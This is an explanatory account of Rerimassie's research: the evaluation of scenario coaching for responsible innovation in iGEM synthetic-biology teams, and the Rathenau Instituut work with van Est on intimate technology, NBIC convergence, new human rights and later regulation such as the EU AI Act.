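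Betten and colleagues looked for four qualities prominent in the literature on RRI. One was anticipation, which means thinking ahead about how a technology and society may affect each other. Students reported that writing a scenario revealed gaps in their plans and made them go back and forth between the design and the outside world. Betten and colleagues did not consider this real systems thinking, because the students paid little attention to the forces that drive innovation.

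Inclusion means opening the discussion to people beyond the usual experts and interested parties. The Groningen team, which was designing a bacterial bandage for burns, first visited a hospital to educate people about its project. It later went back to look for weaknesses in the product and ask about ethics. But students in general still thought a lot about how to explain risks to the public.

On reflexivity, the habit of questioning one's own assumptions and role, all the teams described greater moral awareness. Two Munich students criticised scientists who say that the consequences of their research are none of their business. That idea may have come partly from the Rathenau Instituut's vignettes, since the teams had received some of them as models and one in the collection features such a scientist. The researchers saw no greater awareness of the limits of technical knowledge.

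Responsiveness means changing course in response to public values or new circumstances. Only the Darmstadt team, which Betten coached, changed its design. It planned to engineer bacteria to make a dye for Grätzel cells, which are solar cells that absorb light with a dye instead of silicon. The team wanted to supply electricity to rural Africa, where many people have no reliable grid. Its application scenario used Senegal as an example, and the team concluded that the product would be most useful far from where it was made. Because a powder would be easier and cheaper to ship, the team switched dyes from naringenin to pelargonidin, which is easier to turn into powder, and redesigned the chain of reactions the bacteria use to make it.

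This was a substantial change to the biology, but the team made it because of shipping and cost. The team had invited no members of the public, partly for lack of time. One student recalled how much it had helped to imagine a particular man and his life, but an imagined user can't object to the design. Betten and colleagues concede that the teams' responsiveness had little to do with public values, so even the best case falls short of the Commission's definition.

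None of Rerimassie's four teams changed its design, though the work influenced their plans. Groningen decided to introduce its bandage in hospitals before selling it in shops. Eindhoven, which was doing basic research on attaching molecules to bacteria, identified practical uses for its method.

### How much was due to the coaching

Betten and colleagues conclude that the scenarios had a positive effect on all four qualities. They acknowledge that having different coaches may have affected the results, and that the students were volunteers, so other students might have responded differently. They also think it fair to assume that the teams would have learned different things without coaching. They aimed to find out how scenarios contribute to RRI, not to measure how much.

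The study also had no comparison group, and the Bristol team had worked out its farmers' needs three years before SYNENERGENE began, so some teams do this kind of work without coaching. Each coach did the first analysis of the interviews with his or her own teams, although the coaches then checked each other's work. The students were assessing help from a project that had also given them money. A Darmstadt student had admitted at a workshop that teams are sometimes dishonest about their inventions because they want to win. Students said the scenarios allowed them to be more candid, but interviews can't establish whether they were.

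The interviews are therefore good evidence of how a scenario can help a team, for instance by exposing a gap in its plans, but weak evidence of how often this happens. The project's own assessment on CORDIS is more confident. It describes the cooperation with iGEM as very successful and RRI as now strongly present in the iGEM community.

Personal coaching could reach only a small share of iGEM teams. In 2016 the project supported 8 of 29 applicants, according to SYNENERGENE's *The IGEMer's Guide to the Future*. The project's partners turned the guidelines into an online tool of the same name, which they hoped teams could use with little coaching. But some students in the 2014 study had said that without guidance they would have paid less attention to the scenarios, because they saw the point of them only late in the project.

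## Converging technology, robots and human rights: the work with Rinie van Est

While coaching students who redesigned bacteria, Rerimassie also helped his colleague Rinie van Est with several texts about technology that acts on people. Van Est is listed first on all of them, so they may not fully reflect Rerimassie's own views.

The main text is an essay, van Est's *Intimate Technology* (2014). The title page names van Est as author, "with the assistance of" Rerimassie, Ira van Keulen and the journalist Gaston Dorren, who did the interviews. Rerimassie was on the five-person project team, which started with a weblog in 2011, but he is not among the 35 bloggers van Est thanks. Van Est writes in the first person and mentions his son and niece, so the opinions are best read as his own.

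Rerimassie had a larger part in the Rathenau Instituut's policy brief *Strijd om onze intimiteit* ("Struggle for our intimacy", 2014), which he and van Est edited and based partly on the essay. He was also third of six authors on a report for the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, and fifth of six authors on a paper for a world meeting of national ethics committees. Neither text assigns chapters to individual authors.

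Two later reports dealt with robots. *Working on the robot society*, by Van Est, van Keulen and colleagues (2015), covered technology and employment. Van Est and Gerritsen wrote *Human rights in the robot age* (2017) with assistance from Linda Kool, a senior researcher at the institute. They cite three works to which Rerimassie had contributed, including the essay. He is not an author of either report.

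### Four technologies that feed one another

The texts he worked on start from NBIC convergence, the merging of nano-, bio- and information technology with cognitive science. Each field supplies the others with tools or ideas. Engineers who can work at the scale of a millionth of a millimetre make smaller and better chips, and they need powerful computers to produce materials at that scale. The same equipment gives biologists and brain researchers DNA chips and MRI scans. Biology in turn gives engineers models to copy, such as neural networks and self-repairing materials.

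Most innovation combines existing technologies. In *From Bio to NBIC convergence*, the report for the Council of Europe, Van Est, Stemerding and colleagues (2014) argue that this convergence is different because the border between the physical sciences and the life sciences is dissolving. They see biology becoming technology, for example in synthetic biology, as engineers hope to design cells, organs and brains much as they design bridges and circuits. They also see technology becoming biology, as machines acquire abilities such as learning, self-repair and recognising emotions.

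The term comes from a workshop that the American National Science Foundation held in 2001 to mobilise people and money. The organisers promised a wave of innovation and proposed that publicly funded research should improve the performance of healthy people as well as cure the sick. A European Commission expert group kept the concept but rejected the aim of improving healthy people's performance.

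Van Est, Stemerding and colleagues admit that NBIC is "not a neutral concept", since a vision of the future also attracts funds and sets research agendas, but they still find it fruitful. Their admission is a reason to doubt some of the urgency in these texts. The institute called for ethical debate using a frame that research funders had designed to create excitement, and such a frame makes many separate developments look like a single trend.

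### The argument of *Intimate Technology*

In his essay, Van Est applies the idea of convergence to daily life, arguing that technology is moving into people and between them, gathering knowledge about them, and starting to behave like them.

His clearest example of technology in the body is deep brain stimulation, in which an implanted electrode sends electrical pulses into the brain. It has helped tens of thousands of people with Parkinson's disease. One of them became manic, had an affair with someone else's wife and spent money he didn't have on houses and cars. He did not recognise his behaviour as manic while the device was on, but regretted it when the device was off. He eventually chose to use the device, but only within the protection of a nursing home.

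Technology can change how people see each other. For example, software can make a speaker on screen more persuasive by blending a little of the viewer's own face into the speaker's. The viewer doesn't notice if the blend is subtle.

In the example of technology that knows about people, a Dutch market research firm used software that reads emotions from facial movements to test a film for Stivoro, an anti-smoking foundation. Smokers said afterwards that they appreciated the film, but the software registered anger, sadness and disgust. Ricardo van der Valk, a director at the firm, trusted the software. He opposed using the technique in job interviews because he found that too private, though he said American employers already did so.

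Social robots are the main example of technology that behaves like living beings. A hospital in Hoorn used Paro, a robot shaped like a fluffy white seal, in its geriatrics department. Patients stroked it, relaxed and began to talk about pets they had once owned. The activities counsellor who introduced it considered it an asset but insisted that she had to be there too, because a robot cannot replace a human in care. Van Est also describes Roxxxy, a talking sex robot with a choice of five personalities, and cites the chess player David Levy, who expected marriages between humans and robots to be normal by 2050.

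He compares this with the Industrial Revolution. Industry took its raw materials from nature, and people took more than a century and a half to take the environmental damage seriously. Now people are the raw material, because companies and governments extract data from their bodies, feelings and friendships. If moral principles arrive as late as they did last time, scientists, markets and the military will already have determined how people live with the technology.

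### What citizens and politicians should do

The essay ends with seven demands. Van Est wants people to guard their privacy and the ownership of their data, monitor how information reaches them, protect free choice, keep up their social and emotional skills, and cherish their attention. He does not want machines to take over killing, marriage, love or the care of children and the sick. He also calls for a right not to know, and not to be measured, analysed or coached.

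Some of this is advice for private life, such as the suggestion that friends in a pub stack their phones on the table and whoever picks one up first buys the round. The brief is more concrete because it addresses the cabinet. The Rathenau Instituut advised the government to coordinate its approach across ministries and to appoint a state commission on the consequences for fundamental rights, as it had done in 1999 when the internet was emerging. It also advised the government to promote "technological citizenship", so that people could join the discussion about technology in their lives, and to raise the subject at European level. Finally, it recommended that the government reconsider ratifying the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine (the Oviedo Convention), which the Netherlands had signed but not ratified.

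In his earlier work on synthetic biology, Rerimassie had few products to show politicians. Many products of the converging technologies he studied with van Est were already in people's pockets, but van Est complained that the authorities saw them as gadgets and left them to the market.

### Medical ethics outside the clinic

Rerimassie contributed to a human rights argument about a gap between institutions. In the summer of 2013 the Council of Europe's Committee on Bioethics asked the institute which new technologies might threaten human dignity and human rights. The committee's main legal instrument, the Oviedo Convention, protects people when others apply biology and medicine to them, including in consent, genetic tests and research on embryos.

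Van Est and colleagues found that the committee knew a lot about genetic engineering and organ transplants but much less about brain devices, intelligent machines and software that influences behaviour. They also pointed out that medical technology was moving out of the clinic, where professional norms and strict rules governed its use. One company had launched a device that measures lithium in a drop of blood, for people who take lithium for bipolar disorder and must avoid poisoning. Patients had been going to hospital for this test four or five times a year. Some now wanted to do it at home, while psychiatrists and patient organisations wanted professionals to keep control of it.

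Outside medicine, even such disputes were rare. Neurofeedback, which trains people to change their own brain activity, raised only minor regulatory problems in clinics, but its use in games was largely uncontrolled. Another company sold a bracelet that measures stress at work, which might help employees cope or might extend their employer's control into their private lives. Van Est and his co-authors called the unregulated areas "regulatory wastelands", but thought these areas could also serve as social experiments. They left the committee to decide what to take up, and suggested putting the subject on its agenda as a good first step.

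Rerimassie's contribution is easiest to identify in the chapter on information technology. According to a footnote, the chapter's ethical section is based on the brief that he and van Est edited, and it repeats the brief's question of whether people have a right not to be measured, analysed and coached. The report leaves out his speciality, synthetic biology, on the grounds that research on microbes does not raise human rights issues.

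The later paper, *Rules for the digital human park* (Van Est, Timmer and colleagues, 2018), explains how the gap arose. It compares the editing of human embryos with persuasive technology, which aims to influence behaviour. The paper was first presented in Berlin in 2016. According to its Dutch adaptation, the Rathenau Instituut's *Regels voor het digitale mensenpark* (2018), Van Est and his colleagues wrote it at the request of the German Ethics Council, the World Health Organization and UNESCO.

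The Oviedo Convention banned changes to the genes of future generations in 1997, eighteen years before Chinese scientists reported a largely unsuccessful attempt to edit embryos. Persuasive technology was already in use in 2016, but politicians had hardly discussed its ethics. Van Est, Timmer and colleagues attribute this difference to what people expected from data. From the start, the public assumed that reading genes would lead to changing them. Debate about information technology focused on who collected and held the data, and people thought of computers as tools outside the body. They were slow to see that a profile could be used to steer the person it described.

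In a 2017 report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, van Est and Gerritsen took up the brief's question and proposed two new human rights, a right not to be measured, analysed or coached and a right to meaningful human contact. On 28 April 2017 the Assembly unanimously proposed guidelines on recognising new rights, including the ability to refuse profiling, location tracking and the influence of a "coach". Such recommendations do not bind governments. The Dutch government agreed with the institute that new technologies can either strengthen or undermine human rights.

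European parliamentarians voted on the demand three years after it appeared in van Est's essay. Rerimassie helped promote it through the brief and the 2014 report, but is not credited with any part in the final proposal.

### One problem or several?

Jan Vorstenbosch, one of the bloggers, considered "intimate technology" a contradiction in terms, because intimacy is a human feeling of trust and connection, while technology consists of lifeless devices. Van Est replied that the boundary between the two is shifting. A bigger problem is that the meaning of "intimate" changes from case to case. An implant is intimate because it sits inside the body, a dating app because of what people use it for, and a database because of the secrets in it. Van Est even applies the word to military drones, since their operators may watch a target's family life for days before killing the target.

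The dangers differ by technology. An implant must be safe, and the patient must consent to it. People may have no chance to consent to a camera that reads their faces. The worry about a robot seal is that it will replace human company.

The 2016 paper gives a better reason to treat these technologies together. In it, van Est and colleagues describe a loop of measuring, profiling and intervening. A wristband records someone's heart rate, software compares it with a profile, and an app advises the wearer to change their habits. Personalised advertising works in much the same way. Rules that cover only data collection will not address harm done by the intervention. But the loop is of little help in understanding a hearing implant or a sex robot. "Intimate technology" therefore covers several problems, though many of the examples share one, the use of personal data to steer people without their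 noticing. A state commission could usefully have studied these problems together, but they need separate laws.

### How much the law already covered

European privacy law was stronger than the essay's alarm suggests. The EU's 1995 data protection directive already restricted fully automated decisions with serious effects on people. Van Est and colleagues acknowledge that the European Court of Justice could enforce the rules, and cite its 2014 ruling on Google's search results and its 2015 ruling on data transfers to the United States.

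They still found two weaknesses in the law. It protected individuals, while profiling often works on groups. Its principles, which dated from a time when people filled in forms by hand, governed the collection and fair use of data but gave less protection to people whose surroundings constantly adapt to influence them.

The Oviedo Convention concerns biology and medicine, so Dutch ratification alone would have done almost nothing about computer glasses or advertising profiles. The Rathenau Instituut still thought the convention might be a good basis for protecting dignity when medical technology is used in public life.

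The EU has since passed its AI Act, which bans, among other things, manipulative AI techniques that cause significant harm. Legislators evidently thought the older rules were not enough, which supports the institute's warning on this point.

### How the essay's expectations have fared

Van Est expected Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, to reach the market in 2014, and imagined that passers-by would soon read each other's names and feelings through such glasses. Google sold Glass to the American public that year, but stopped in January 2015. Van Est was more careful elsewhere, noting that nobody had a reliable "happiness button" for the brain and that a bracelet warning home investors about their emotions had quietly disappeared.

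Early in the essay he also mentions a smart camera that can tell from a woman's face whether she is fertile, but near the end he admits that no such camera exists. He included it to remind readers of what people can sense without machines. It doesn't stand out among the real products and prototypes around it, so readers have good reason to be wary of the other examples.

His questions about emotion recognition now have a partial answer. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions from their faces or voices at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the ban includes job applicants, so the law now draws the line where van der Valk did, and his own market research remains legal. The act's preamble also expresses serious doubts about the science, because people show emotions differently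 across cultures and situations. Van Est worried mostly that machines would know people too well, and his essay pays little attention to the danger that they may also misread them.

He was too cautious about artificial companions. He reported that some people expected romantic partner machines in the "distant future", and he pictured them mainly as robots with bodies. The chatbots he described worked in customer service, like Ikea's Anna. Yet the AI companions that teenagers now use are mostly software on a phone. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, surveyed about a thousand American teenagers for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) and found that 72 percent had used an AI companion at least once and about half used one regularly.

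Van Est feared that handing love and care to machines would lead to "a future of loneliness". The evidence on that is still mixed. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed nearly a thousand people for four weeks and found that those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and socialised less with other people. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavier use.
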